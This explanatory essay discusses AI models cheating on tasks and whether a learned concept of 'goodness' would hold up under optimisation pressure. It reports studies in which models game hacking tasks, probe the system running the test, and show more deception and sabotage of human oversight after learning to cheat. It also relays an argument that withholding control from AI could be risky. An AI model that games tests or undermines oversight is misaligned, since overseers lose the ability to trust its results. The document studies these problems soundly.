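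Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean failing the task. Under those instructions, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, so the models could recognize and avoid most of it, but they didn't until the instructions made avoiding it important. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the internet for solutions to probing the system that ran the test.

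Learning to cheat may also affect how a model behaves more generally. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of human oversight. Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model has good values either. GPT-6.2 Astra may avoid cheating because it has something like a commitment to honest work, or because its training penalized the kinds of shortcuts such tests contain. Both explanations fit the 0.8% rate in the 25 scenarios, but they could predict very different behavior when the stakes are higher or the shortcut is new.

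### Would "good" hold up under pressure?

The difference between natural and merely convergent abstractions matters most for values. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, acquired a fairly general concept of goodness in training, and that this concept may be a natural abstraction. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, if goodness is a natural abstraction, capable learners trained on human data should find something close to it, and giving AI systems more control would be less dangerous. Withholding that control could even be risky, because people might retrain such systems away from goodness and towards narrower goals of their own.

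If the concept is only convergent, the AI's idea of goodness and ours might agree in nearly every case anyone has checked and still differ elsewhere. A very powerful AI would search hard for the actions that score highest under its concept, which could lead it to the cases where the two differ, as happens with adversarial images. The post therefore describes heavy reinforcement learning after text training as worrying, even for a model that really is good at the start. It leaves open which of the two views is right.

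One commenter who otherwise defended the idea of natural abstractions guessed that "good" as humans know it isn't one, but thought it might be one for a system whose task is to predict people. That would be enough for the system to have a concept of human values, but not enough to make it act on them, since it could use the concept to predict people without using it to choose its own actions.

Another commenter traced moral ideas to evolution. Humans are intelligent primates who live and cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and ideas like "good" may suit any creature that lives this way. Human cultures could share these ideas while, say, intelligent insects that live in colonies lacked them. Someone replied by asking whether the concept in language models should then be substantially different too, since they never lived in such groups, and how anyone could find out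 before handing over our fate to them.

Nobody in the discussion answered this, but the work on images suggests a partial test. Researchers could start with ordinary good deeds, use a search program to change them step by step to raise a model's rating of how good they are, and then ask people to judge the results. If people recognized the highest-rated actions as unusually good, the model's concept of "good" would have held up under at least that much searching. If people found them bizarre or horrible, the concept would have the same weakness as the classifier's concept of an apple.
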